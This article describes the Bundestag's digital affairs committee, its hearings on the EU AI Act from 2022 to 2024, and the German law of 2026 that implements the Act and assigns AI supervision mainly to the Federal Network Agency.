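# The Bundestag Committee on Digital Affairs and its work on AI

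## What the committee does and who has led it

The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of the German federal parliament, prepares most of its decisions in standing committees. One of these, the Committee on Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, handles digital policy, including artificial intelligence (AI). It has 30 members, and Hansjörg Durz of the Christian Social Union (CSU) has chaired it since May 2025. The Bundestag founded the committee in 2014 under another name and at first gave it little more than an advisory role. In 2026 the committee was in charge of the German law that implements the AI Act, the European Union regulation on AI that has been in force since 1 August 2024.

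### How the committee works

The German constitution requires committees for foreign affairs, defence, petitions and the European Union, and ordinary statutes require two more, one for the budget and one for elections, immunity and procedure. Parliament is otherwise free to choose its committees, according to the Bundestag's *Verzeichnis der Ausschüsse* (2025), a directory of its committees since 1990. So each newly elected Bundestag decides whether to have a digital committee and how large it should be. The full Bundestag votes on a motion that lists all the committees. All six parliamentary groups signed the 2021 motion, *Einsetzung von Ausschüssen* (2021), but only the two governing groups signed the next one, *Einsetzung von Ausschüssen* (2025).

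Committee seats are divided among the parliamentary groups (*Fraktionen*) in proportion to their size. A group consists of the members of one party, or of allied parties such as the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and its Bavarian partner, the CSU. At the 2025 election the CDU/CSU won 208 of 630 seats, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) 152, the Social Democrats (SPD) 120, the Greens 85 and the left-wing party Die Linke 64. A proportional division of 30 committee seats would give them 10, 7, 6, 4 and 3, in that order. *Ausschussbesetzung 21. WP* (2025), the list of committee places published by Die Linke im Bundestag, also lists three seats for that group. By this calculation the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, hold 16 of the 30 seats, just enough to win any vote on which they agree.

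A group's size also determines how many committee chairs it may claim, according to the Bundestag's *Besetzung des Ausschussvorsitzes*, which cites § 12 of the Rules of Procedure. Committee members can still vote a candidate down, as three committees did with AfD candidates after the 2021 election. In December 2025 the AfD was the second-largest group but chaired none of the 24 standing committees. The digital committee has so far had chairs only from the CDU/CSU, the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP).

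Legislative work begins when the plenary refers a bill to a lead committee, which prepares the Bundestag's decision, and usually to several advisory committees, which only give the lead committee their opinions. On 20 March 2026 the plenary referred the government's bill for the implementing law to the digital committee as lead committee and to five advisory committees: interior, legal affairs and consumer protection, budget, labour and social affairs, and culture and media. All five voted on 10 June 2026, the date of the lead committee's recommendation, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). Four of them voted on the package of amendments that the governing groups had tabled in the lead committee. Opinions that arrive on the last day and endorse a finished text can hardly have shaped it, so the choice of lead committee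 matters a good deal.

On many subjects the digital committee advises another committee that has the lead. In March 2026 the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 23. Sitzung* (2026) included a Green motion on nature, climate and civil society. The environment committee had the lead, the digital committee was one of eight advisory committees, and all of them had to vote by a fixed date.

When it is the lead committee on a bill, the committee can rewrite the bill in detail. Its recommendation (*Beschlussempfehlung*) is a printed proposal on how the Bundestag should vote, which sets out every amendment clause by clause. It includes a report by the rapporteurs, the members whom the parliamentary groups have put in charge of the bill. The committee may add a resolution with requests to the government. None of this has legal force until the plenary adopts it. The plenary has little reason to change the text,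 because the groups hold much the same share of seats in both bodies and a majority that has carried an amendment in committee can carry it again.

Before it decides, the committee may hold a public hearing where outside experts give statements and answer questions. The parliamentary groups propose the experts. The Bundestag's *Sachverständigenliste Datenpolitik* (2024), the list of experts for a 2024 hearing on data policy, identifies in footnotes which group proposed each expert; the Greens proposed Aline Blankertz of Wikimedia. Because the parties select the panel, the number of experts for or against a bill is weak evidence of opinion in the field. The committee also invites experts to less formal discussions (*Fachgespräche*).

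The committee spends much of its time on own-initiative business (*Selbstbefassung*), meaning subjects that nobody has referred to it. The committee secretariat's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021), which covers the 2017–2021 term, cites § 62(1) of the Bundestag's Rules of Procedure as the basis for this right and reports that members used it in nearly every session. For example, they questioned a Facebook representative about the transfer of user data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In September 2025, the government had to report on the United States' AI Action Plan, the first item on the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 7. Sitzung* (2025). Own-initiative business gives members information and a chance to press ministers, but it does not produce a bill.

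The committee held 74 of its 85 sessions between 2018 and 2021 in private. It can open individual agenda items to the public, as it did in November 2025 for a government report on a Franco-German summit (Bundestag, *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung*, 2025).

European law further limits what the committee can change. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and neither the committee nor the plenary can amend it. While the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, the Bundestag could try to influence the German government's position in Brussels, and the committee under Tabea Rößner began to hear experts on it. Once the Act was in force, the national legislator still had to arrange its enforcement. Each member state must designate at least one notifying authority, which is responsible for the bodies that assess AI systems, and at least one market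 surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems on the market obey the law. The committee could amend the German rules on which authorities do this work, how they cooperate, and what procedure governs fines.

### From the Digital Agenda to state modernisation

The idea of a permanent committee for internet policy came from a study commission on the internet and digital society, whose members supported it across party lines. The commission published its final report in April 2013. On 13 February 2014, the Bundestag set up the Committee on the Digital Agenda on a joint motion of all four groups then in parliament. According to the Bundestag's *Der Ausschuss Digitale Agenda* (2017), the committee's account of its first term, it had 16 members: seven from the CDU/CSU, five from the SPD and two each from Die Linke and the Greens.

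The committee's first chair, Jens Koeppen (CDU/CSU), called digitalisation "a breathtaking transformation of our entire society", according to the Bundestag's *Committee on the Digital Agenda*. Because digital questions cut across the work of many committees, the new committee usually had only an advisory role. Michael Rotert, chairman of the internet industry association eco, complained about this in eco's *Geschäftsbericht und Rechnungslegung 2014* and took it as a sign that politicians had misunderstood the speed of the internet. The committee was more active as a forum, holding 22 public hearings in its first term, including one on the effects of robotics in June 2016 and one on AI and robotics on 22 March 2017.

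The next Bundestag kept the name and enlarged the committee to 21 members, plus one who belonged to no parliamentary group. It also gave the committee lead responsibility for four papers, which were three government communications on digital and data strategy and the European Commission's data strategy. None was a bill, so the lead role gave the committee no legislative power in that term. The committee formally took note of all four papers on 19 May 2021, in one case 27 months after the plenary had referred the paper. None of the committee's 11 public hearings and expert discussions that term was about AI. The Bundestag had set up a separate study commission on AI in those years.

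In December 2021 the body became the Committee on Digital Affairs (*Ausschuss für Digitales*). The motion provided for 34 seats, as many as for the economic and transport committees; the later directory gives 33. The SPD had ten full members in December 2023, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023). For January 2025, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025) lists five Greens, four members each from the FDP and the AfD, one from Die Linke and one unattached member, Joana Cotar. If Cotar was additional to the 33, as the unattached member was in the previous term, that leaves nine seats for the CDU/CSU.

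The committee took its present name in May 2025 to match the new Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation under Karsten Wildberger. A committee that mirrors a ministry is the natural lead committee for that ministry's bills, which largely answers the complaint of 2014. But the wider remit also means that members must divide their time among more subjects. The committee's page, the Bundestag's *Ausschuss für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2025), describes subjects ranging from the regulated use of AI to simpler administrative procedures and better law-making. In January 2026, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 14. Sitzung* (2026) also still listed the government's open-data strategy, a paper from the 2017–2021 term.

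| Term | Committee | Members | Chair | Deputy chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | Digital Agenda | 16 | Jens Koeppen (CDU/CSU), from 19 February 2014 | Gerold Reichenbach (SPD) |
| 2018–2021 | Digital Agenda | 21 | Jimmy Schulz (FDP), from 31 January 2018 to his death on 25 November 2019; Manuel Höferlin (FDP), from 18 December 2019 | Hansjörg Durz (CDU/CSU) |
| 2021–2025 | Digital Affairs | 33 | Tabea Rößner (Greens), from December 2021 | Anna Kassautzki (SPD) |
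| Since 2025 | Digital Affairs and State Modernisation | 30 | Hansjörg Durz (CDU/CSU), from 22 May 2025 | Anna Lührmann (Greens) |

Rößner, born in 1966, studied musicology, art history and media studies and worked as a journalist for the public broadcasters Hessischer Rundfunk and ZDF and the private channel RTL. Her last post before she entered the Bundestag in 2009 was as a planning editor at ZDF, according to *Tabea Rößner*, a speaker profile from the Berlin digital conference re:publica. She co-chaired the Greens in Rhineland-Palatinate from 2001 to 2006 and later spoke for her parliamentary group on media, the creative industries and digital infrastructure. She did not stand for re-election in 2025.

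Durz spent years as the committee's deputy chair, under Schulz and Höferlin, before becoming chair. He specialises in networks. *Berichterstatterlisten nach Arbeitsgruppen*, a provisional CDU/CSU list published by the news service Table.Briefings, lists Durz as responsible for fixed-line broadband, net neutrality and the Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*), which regulates telecoms, energy and post. The implementing law makes that agency the central AI supervisor, so Durz has long dealt with the authority on which German enforcement now depends. He was still chair in July 2026, when he signed the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 31. Sitzung* (2026).

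### Who handles AI for each party

Three offices in the Bundestag's parliamentary groups are easy to confuse. A rapporteur (*Berichterstatter*) is the member whom a group puts in charge of a particular bill or subject in a committee, and who negotiates the text. A coordinator (*Obmann* or *Obfrau*, plural *Obleute*) organises the group's work in the committee as a whole. A spokesperson presents the group's line on a policy field to the public. For example, a press release of the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion names Jens Zimmermann as the group's spokesperson on digital policy. In the CDU/CSU, a working group also supports the committee members. *Wahlergebnisse Fraktionssitzung* (2025) records that Franziska Hoppermann was elected to lead the working group on digital affairs in June 2025 by 165 votes to 12. That post made her an important voice on digital policy but not the rapporteur on AI.

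The recommendation of June 2026 shows who the five rapporteurs on the implementing law are in the present term, since all of them signed it. The CDU/CSU list also gives one of them, Marvin Schulz, AI and its regulation as a standing subject, alongside the digital economy, AI computing centres and blockchain. Carolin Wagner was already a full member of the committee in the previous term.

Roles in the earlier term are less clear. Ronja Kemmer's curriculum vitae (2026) lists her as CDU/CSU coordinator in the committee from December 2021 to February 2025. An economist by training and a member for Ulm since 2014, she had held the same role in the study commission on AI from 2018 to 2020, which made her an obvious person to handle the AI Act for her group. The table includes her because of these roles, not because of a formal appointment as rapporteur. A dash means that the name is not established.

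| Parliamentary group | 2021–2025 | Implementing law, as of 10 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Ronja Kemmer (coordinator) | Marvin Schulz |
| SPD | – | Carolin Wagner |
| AfD | – | Robin Jünger |
| Greens | – | Rebecca Lenhard |
| Die Linke | – | Sonja Lemke |
| FDP | – | not in the Bundestag since 2025 |

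## Hearings on the AI Act under Tabea Rößner, 2021–2025

The committee, chaired by Tabea Rößner, heard experts on AI regulation in September 2022, May 2023 and May 2024. The EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act when the first two hearings took place. By the third, the text was final and the member states were days away from adopting it, so the committee asked what Germany could still decide for itself.

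### The AI Act in outline

The Act classifies AI systems by the risk their use creates. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, manipulation that exploits people's weaknesses and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition by the police in public places. High-risk systems include AI in products such as medical devices and AI that selects job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, its provider must control the risks, check the training data, document how the system works, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Chatbots and AI-generated images are subject only to transparency duties, and most other systems are subject to none.

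The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems.

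At the third hearing, in 2024, Kilian Groß, head of the Commission's unit for AI policy, explained how much room the AI Act leaves for national law (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, verbatim minutes, 2024). Member states choose their own authorities, but they may add stricter rules only where the Act expressly allows it, chiefly on biometric identification and on AI at work. They may restrict how people use an AI system but not its sale, because restricting sales would split the single market.

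### The draft Act and generative AI

| Hearing | Subject | Experts and officials |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2022 | Draft AI Act, competitiveness and blockchain | Patrick Glauner (Deggendorf Institute of Technology, standing in for the AI companies' association), Jonas Andrulis (AI developer Aleph Alpha), Michael Backes (CISPA research centre), Joachim Bühler (association of the TÜV testing companies), Jürgen Geuter (ART+COM), Catelijne Muller (Dutch AI organisation ALLAI), Angela Müller (AlgorithmWatch), Oliver Suchy (trade union federation DGB) |
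| 24 May 2023 | Generative AI | Andrulis, Philipp Hacker (European University Viadrina), Natali Helberger (University of Amsterdam), Christian Kellermann (HTW Berlin), Muller, Rasmus Rothe (AI companies' association), Sandra Wachter (University of Oxford), Doris Weßels (Kiel University of Applied Sciences); Ulrich Kelber (federal data protection commissioner), Gerhard Schabhüser (Federal Office for Information Security, BSI) |
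| 15 May 2024 | National leeway in implementing the Act | Nicole Büttner-Thiel (startup association), Lina Ehrig (consumer federation vzbv), Lajla Fetic (AI governance expert), Glauner, Robert Kilian (AI companies' association), David Roth-Isigkeit (University of Administrative Sciences, Speyer), Suchy, Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann (AlgorithmWatch); Groß (European Commission) |

The deputy chair, Anna Kassautzki, presided over the 2022 hearing. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), much of the dispute in the opening statements concerned the definition of AI. Glauner objected that the Commission's draft covered every statistical method, so that a pocket calculator would count as AI. Backes viewed the Act more favourably but also found the definition much too broad. Müller, whose organisation studies the social effects of algorithms, wanted to keep it broad because a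 simple system can do as much harm as a complex one. A Dutch court had stopped one simple system on human rights grounds. Another speaker, Muller, added the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a system wrongly flagged tens of thousands of people as potential fraudsters.

Bühler thought the definition mattered less than the high-risk class, which he cited estimates as putting at 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems. He wanted independent testing for all high-risk systems. For stand-alone software, the draft required it only for facial recognition. His association's members sell such tests and would have gained from the change, but Muller, who had no such interest, made the same demand in 2023.

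Two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, two experts disagreed about how far AI would go. Andrulis expected general-purpose AI to concentrate capabilities in a few companies, as had happened in cloud computing, and feared that Germany would become merely a customer. Geuter thought lawmakers were writing rules for a fiction. He cited the American researcher Gary Marcus for the view that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, had largely reached its conceptual limits.

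The governing parties were meanwhile trying to keep the draft strict. The SPD-Fraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022), a press release from the day of the hearing, quotes the group's rapporteur, Parsa Marvi. The group shared the German government's objection to the Czech Council presidency's compromise text, which would have loosened the classification of AI systems. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 18. Sitzung* (2022) records that the committee publicly discussed UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI two days after the hearing.

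By May 2023 generative AI had its own hearing. The Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog* (2023), the list of questions the parliamentary groups sent to the experts, asked whether the Act's risk classes suited generative AI. The alternative was an analysis of systemic risks like the one the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. The Act classifies systems by their use, but a foundation model, a large model on which other companies build their products, has no single use.

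The experts disagreed about who should bear the duties. Andrulis, whose company built such models, compared the draft to making computer manufacturers answer for nasty letters written on their machines. He said his company could neither foresee nor control what its customers did. Rothe also wanted to regulate the purpose rather than the model, and preferred private certification to fixed rules that would soon be out of date. Wachter replied that some risks, including bias, disinformation and poor explainability, are present in the model wherever it is used. She compared the model to potter's clay, which the supplier must make sure is not poisonous, even though the potter decides what to make of it and the buyer how to use it. Hacker took a middle position, proposing minimum standards for all models but leaving most of the risk management at the level of the application.

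Wachter's argument is stronger on this point, because a company that builds on someone else's model cannot repair the model's training data and often cannot even inspect it. But the argument does not settle how heavy the duties should be, and smaller developers had a reasonable case for lighter ones. Hacker warned that fixed compliance costs could leave the market to Google and Microsoft.

Muller gave the strongest warnings about powerful models. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) records her listing risks that ranged from manipulation and deepfakes to unexpected behaviour such as self-replication. She rejected the claim that nobody could foresee the risks, since OpenAI had itself described many of them for its model GPT-4. To those who called the requirements technically impossible, she answered that the difficulty of building brakes would not justify selling a car without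 them, and that society could wait until the systems were better. Rothe accepted that there were long-term risks but thought that nobody yet knew what form they would take.

Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke then asked whether national or international authorities should examine high-risk systems and foundation models before their release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just proposed something similar to the US Senate. Muller, whom Die Linke had proposed as an expert according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023), said yes. Domscheit-Berg also asked Schabhüser about security risks, including malicious code and attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. He rated the threat as fairly high and doubted that the draft covered it in enough depth.

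The final Act took a middle course, placing duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable models, but not requiring an authority to approve a model before release. The hearing probably had little effect on this outcome. Two committees of the European Parliament had already voted for duties on foundation models on 11 May, and the German government, which the Bundestag could hope to influence, was one of 27 governments in the Council.

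### National leeway: the hearing of May 2024

The committee held the 2024 hearing on its own initiative, before the government had a bill. Each parliamentary group had five minutes per round for both questions and answers, and Die Linke, by then too small to be a full group, had half that. Most members questioned experts whose views were close to their own. The FDP questioned only Büttner-Thiel, and Die Linke only Vieth-Ditlmann. The format made positions clear but seldom required an expert to answer an opponent.

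Nearly everyone wanted a single point of contact for AI supervision. Büttner-Thiel feared that startups would wait while two or three authorities disagreed about data protection, risk and market surveillance. Kilian recommended placing the supervisor in an existing federal authority such as the Federal Network Agency, with a task force to ensure that regional and sectoral authorities read the Act the same way. Kilian wanted the financial regulator BaFin to remain responsible for AI in banks because it already had rules on testing their credit risk models. Ehrig also leaned towards the Federal Network Agency, which already coordinated the authorities under the Digital Services Act.

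Glauner disagreed, arguing that AI is part of farm machinery, industrial plant and much else, so no single authority could know enough to supervise it all and each sector's authority had to learn about AI. He also did not want data protection or consumer protection officials to take the lead. Fetic wanted to centralise complaints and contact with Brussels but leave banking and medical AI to the specialist authorities. She declined to choose between the Federal Network Agency and the data protection authorities, saying that politicians should decide. The agency would need more knowledge of fundamental rights, she said, and the data protection authorities would need more experience of product testing. She added that building a new authority would take longer than the twelve months available.

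The constitutional lawyer Roth-Isigkeit raised the most serious difficulty. He said that either a federal authority or the 16 states (*Länder*) could supervise AI, but that a federal centre working jointly with state authorities would be unlawful mixed administration. This objection applies to the part of Kilian's plan that involved the states, but not to his point about BaFin, which is a federal body. Nobody asked Kilian to respond. Rößner asked Roth-Isigkeit whether a federal solution needed a constitutional amendment, a treaty with the states or only a law. He thought Article 87(3) of the constitution already gave the federation the power. His colleague Mario Martini favoured a treaty, in case a federal supervisor also had to oversee AI in the states' own administrations. Roth-Isigkeit did not expect this, since the Act mainly regulates the companies that supply AI.

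Fetic wanted an independent authority with its own budget. She mentioned BaFin, which spends several hundred million euros a year, as a comparison, but did not claim that AI supervision would cost as much. According to Roth-Isigkeit, the Act requires authorities to act independently and impartially but demands less independence than data protection law does, which left the legislator a choice.

Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) remarked that everyone talked of cutting bureaucracy, yet the planned structure confused even specialists. She also pointed out that the government had not continued its AI strategy, and asked twice where the staff would come from. Kilian advised hiring at once and making it easier to move between business and public service. Glauner wanted higher pay, because the state often placed computer scientists with master's degrees in a grade below their qualification, but he would rather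 most of them worked in industry and research than in supervision.

The Act gives people the right to complain to the market surveillance authority. Ehrig feared that offices would pass complainants back and forth, and wanted the central authority to stay responsible for each complaint from start to finish. Ehrig and Vieth-Ditlmann also called for an independent advisory board. Ehrig wanted it to bring together civil society, research and business, to have the power to demand information about particular systems, and to publish its opinions. Rößner said that market surveillance differs from the regulation of content, where German law already had such a board, and asked Groß for his view. He replied that the EU level already had bodies for civil society and science, and that it was up to each member state to consider a national board.

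Every member state must set up at least one regulatory sandbox (*Reallabor*), in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision. Büttner-Thiel hoped for a fast process in which a startup could enter as a whole company, without a new application for each product change. She also wanted the authority to separate its advisers from its inspectors, because founders do not speak openly to someone who is looking for mistakes. Glauner cautioned that a sandbox does not relax the Act's requirements, although the authority may refrain from imposing fines. Kemmer called sandboxes a second-best solution, since companies should be able to innovate in the real world. Roth-Isigkeit suggested leaving sandboxes to the German states, which could compete as centres of innovation.

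Ehrig, Vieth-Ditlmann and Roth-Isigkeit all supported a ban on remote biometric identification by private parties in public spaces, and no expert spoke against it in the session. Vieth-Ditlmann, who was thinking of supermarkets, department stores and petrol stations, argued that data protection law already prohibited the practice and that the German law only needed to make this clear. Ehrig considered that protection weak in practice because few people can enforce their rights against a camera operator. Roth-Isigkeit proposed putting the ban in the Federal Data Protection Act.

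State use of AI was a harder question. The coalition parties had opposed biometric surveillance in public in their 2021 agreement, and Domscheit-Berg asked whether Germany therefore had to use all the leeway the Act allowed. Vieth-Ditlmann wanted a ban without exceptions. He saw no sense in treating real-time recognition more strictly than the later analysis of recordings, because later analysis permits more detailed profiles and gives authorities a reason to store footage longer. Roth-Isigkeit agreed that the existing legal bases for police use were no longer sufficient, but pointed out that the states are responsible for preventing danger and could in principle pass their own laws.

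Suchy also wanted employers to assess the effects of AI on their staff before introducing it, and works councils to take part from the beginning. When Armand Zorn (SPD) asked for concrete proposals, Suchy conceded that the DGB had not yet finished its legal wording. Vieth-Ditlmann called for a public register of every AI system in the public sector, since the EU database would list only high-risk ones. A year earlier, Domscheit-Berg had reported that federal ministries and their agencies used more than 100 AI systems, and that the government had refused to give her any information about the security agencies.

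The dangers of the most capable models were prominent in 2023, but the parties did not ask about them in 2024 because the Act had made the Commission responsible for such models. Zorn did ask what progress the AI Office had made. Groß expected it to have about 100 staff, all in place by the end of 2025.

### Rößner's own views

As chair, Rößner introduced the experts and kept time. She gave her own opinions mostly in her opening remarks, which were cautious because she was also speaking for the whole committee. Members of most parliamentary groups could have endorsed her 2023 and 2024 statements. In 2023 she proposed "Generative AI made in Europe" as a guiding idea, meaning fair rules, careful use of sensitive data, high standards of transparency and consumer protection, and effective supervision. She also wanted lawmakers to consider copyright, data protection, media law and liability alongside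 the AI Act. In 2024 she asked for legal certainty and little bureaucracy for companies, and for a supervisor strong enough to enforce the rules.

Her questions as a Green member were more pointed. In 2023 she asked Helberger whether the AI Act should scale duties with the number of users, as the Digital Services Act does with its threshold of 45 million in the EU, and whether foundation models could gain power over public opinion. The second question fits her background in broadcasting. Helberger favoured lighter duties for small providers, but not an exemption, and thought the companies behind the models might well gain such power. In 2024 Rößner asked about the advisory board, the powers of the states, and how sandboxes could help startups while protecting fundamental rights, but she did not endorse a particular authority.

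### The end of the coalition

At the close of the 2024 hearing, Rößner promised that the committee would follow the implementation of the Act. It had little time to do so, because the coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP collapsed on 6 November 2024, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz (SPD) dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner (FDP). No implementing bill reached the Bundestag before the election of 23 February 2025.

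The AI Act's first bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, but no German law designated an authority to enforce them. The EU deadline for naming the authorities was 2 August 2025. The next government took office on 6 May and the new committee started later that month, so both had less than three months to meet it.

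## The German law implementing the AI Act, 2025–2026

Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline for naming the authorities. It designates the authorities, provides for advice and a regulatory sandbox, and sets some smaller fines. The committee kept the government's choice of authorities almost unchanged. Most of its amendments dealt with coordination, complaints and later evaluation.

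### From the ministry's draft to the first reading

The new digital ministry (BMDS) had a draft, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), ready in September 2025. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The committee decided on 25 February to hold a public hearing, before the plenary formally referred the bill on Friday 20 March. The experts appeared the following Monday, so they had to prepare their written statements before or around the first reading.

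The states responded through the Bundesrat, which represents their governments. On 27 March it proposed deleting the paragraph that left supervision of AI in regulated products to the existing product safety authorities, and adding this work to the Federal Network Agency's duties (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). The change would have relieved the states of part of the new supervision, but the paragraph stayed in the law.

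### Who supervises what

The Federal Network Agency supervises every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. The final text of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) contains large exceptions to this rule.

| AI systems | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| In products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | The federal or state authority that already supervises the product |
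| Directly connected with a regulated financial activity | BaFin, for the firms it supervises |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes | UKIM, a chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
| Supplied or used by public bodies of the states | Authorities designated under state law |
| Used by media providers for journalism or advertising | Authorities designated under state law |
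| All others | Federal Network Agency |

The rule for state bodies takes precedence over UKIM's remit. Policing in Germany is mainly a state matter, so UKIM will supervise the AI of the federal police but not that of the 16 state police forces.

In another exception, the Federal Network Agency needs the Finance Ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers against a federal tax authority it suspects of breaking the AI Act. If the two do not agree within the period the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case, and so supervises AI in its own administration. No authority may fine a public body.

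A coordination and competence centre at the Federal Network Agency is supposed to coordinate the authorities in this structure. It advises them on difficult cases and works towards a uniform reading of the Act, but it cannot give the states instructions. Roth-Isigkeit's 2024 warning against unlawful mixed administration probably explains why the centre's powers are so weak.

The agency is also the central office for complaints. It passes a complaint to the responsible authority and tells the complainant which one that is. It does not stay responsible until the complaint is settled, although in 2024 vzbv had wanted it to.

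### The hearing of 23 March 2026

Seven experts attended at the suggestion of a parliamentary group. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) records that the committee itself invited the heads of three federal authorities. The list includes nobody proposed by the AfD.

| Expert | Organisation | Invited on the proposal of |
|---|---|---|
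| Patrick Glauner | Deggendorf Institute of Technology | CDU/CSU |
| Robert Kilian | AI companies' association | CDU/CSU |
| Marvin Pawelczyk | Bitkom, the digital industry association | CDU/CSU |
| Miika Blinn | Consumer federation vzbv | SPD |
| Lajla Fetic | appliedAI Institute for Europe | SPD |
| Jonas Botta | German Research Institute for Public Administration | Greens |
| Pia Sombetzki | AlgorithmWatch | Die Linke |
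| Klaus Müller | Federal Network Agency (president) | Committee |
| Claudia Plattner | Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (president) | Committee |
| Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider | Federal data protection commissioner | Committee |

Three of the seven, Glauner, Kilian and Fetic, had already advised the committee in 2024. The bill's division by sector was close to what Glauner had recommended then. Fetic and Kilian accepted the Federal Network Agency as the central authority but feared that too many others would be involved.

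Fetic (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, expected a three-digit number of German authorities to have AI tasks, whereas Spain and Poland had each named one. She would have preferred more centralisation but thought it would require at least examining a treaty with the states, for which the government had little time. She therefore concentrated on helping the authorities work together. She recommended a formal procedure, led by the Federal Network Agency, for reaching a common position when authorities disagreed about a system. She also wanted the agency to analyse complaints for patterns and publish the results.

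In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026) considered companies that sell the same software to schools or local administrations throughout Germany. If two state authorities make different demands on the users, the company has to satisfy both, even if only one authority supervises the company itself. Kilian pointed to data protection, where voluntary coordination among the German authorities had often failed to prevent such differences. He proposed a "comply or explain" rule. A lead authority, normally the Federal Network Agency, would draft an interpretation, and a state authority that departed from it would have to give its reasons openly and notify the centre. Because the state would still make the decision, this would probably have raised fewer constitutional problems than binding instructions.

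Kilian also doubted that the planned staff would be enough. The bill provided 43 posts at the Federal Network Agency, 33.2 for specialist work and 9.8 for general administration. Spain's AI agency had about 55 people for a slightly narrower task and a much smaller AI industry. Kilian cited surveys suggesting that 20 to 40 per cent of the AI systems companies use could be high-risk, well above the estimates Bühler had cited in 2022. One of the surveys came from his own association, whose members have an interest in showing that the Act is burdensome, but the comparison with Spain does not depend on these surveys. He wanted the number of posts to grow without new budget negotiations each time.

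Kilian also asked for procedural changes. An appeal against a BaFin decision does not suspend it, and he warned that it could bankrupt a company with only one product before a court had ruled. He wanted to limit immediate enforcement to serious, demonstrable dangers. He also wanted companies to be able to discuss unfinished products with the Federal Network Agency in confidence. He proposed that the agency run its sandbox through a team separate from its inspectors and judge that team by how many companies completed the programme. The committee adopted none of these changes.

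Fetic, too, wanted a more ambitious sandbox, with enough money for real testing as well as legal advice. She supported the exemption of public bodies from fines only if they received intensive advice and training. Her reason for supporting it was that the risk of a fine might deter them from using AI for the public good.

The committee's report refers to the recording of the oral evidence instead of summarising it. Some of the organisations restated their positions when the law was passed. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Bitkom welcomed the greater legal certainty. It also warned, according to heise's *Bundestag passes AI law*, that authorities in different states might judge identical systems differently. AlgorithmWatch criticised the lack of a compulsory public register of the AI that public authorities use. The data protection authorities had asked to supervise the most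 sensitive high-risk systems themselves, but the law only requires the market surveillance authorities to involve them where their responsibilities are affected.

### What the committee changed

The CDU/CSU and SPD tabled the amendments, which the committee adopted on 10 June. The committee's report of the same day gives the reasons for each.

A new part of the law requires the government to evaluate the supervisory structure twice and report both results to the Bundestag. The first evaluation is due within 18 months and covers practical experience and cooperation between the authorities. The second is due within three years, covers effectiveness, staff and money, and must take account of companies, consumer organisations, employers, trade unions and civil society. Fetic had asked for a first review of the Federal Network Agency's advisory services after 12 months. The committee moved closer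 to her timetable, though its evaluation has a different subject.

Under the government's bill, the coordination centre would have given expert help when another authority asked for it. It may now offer training and non-binding recommendations for inspections on its own initiative, including on the risk that an AI system discriminates.

The centre may also set up a federal-state committee on AI, in which the authorities compare how they handle actual cases. These exchanges are also non-binding. The committee meets the demand for regular contact, but it does not include Kilian's proposed duty for dissenting authorities to explain themselves, which would have put pressure on them.

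The committee wrote into the law that the complaints system must be easy to find and use, accessible to people with disabilities, and suitable for submitting sufficiently precise complaints. The bill had referred only to the federal rules on accessible information technology. The Federal Network Agency must also publish on its website which authority is responsible for what, and the committee's report suggests a simple chart for this.

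Another amendment created a register of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure, such as systems controlling electricity or water supply. Providers must enter their systems before putting them on the market, and federal bodies must register before using such systems. Public bodies of the states are exempt. The register is not public, and the Federal Network Agency may share entries only with the responsible German authorities, the European Commission and other bodies named in the AI Act. The AI Act already required a national register for these systems, so the amendment filled a gap in the bill but did not provide the public information about the state's own AI that had been called for.

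The committee also gave the Finance Ministry more say. The Federal Network Agency now needs the ministry's agreement to take action against the VBL, the pension institution for public employees, as well as against tax authorities.

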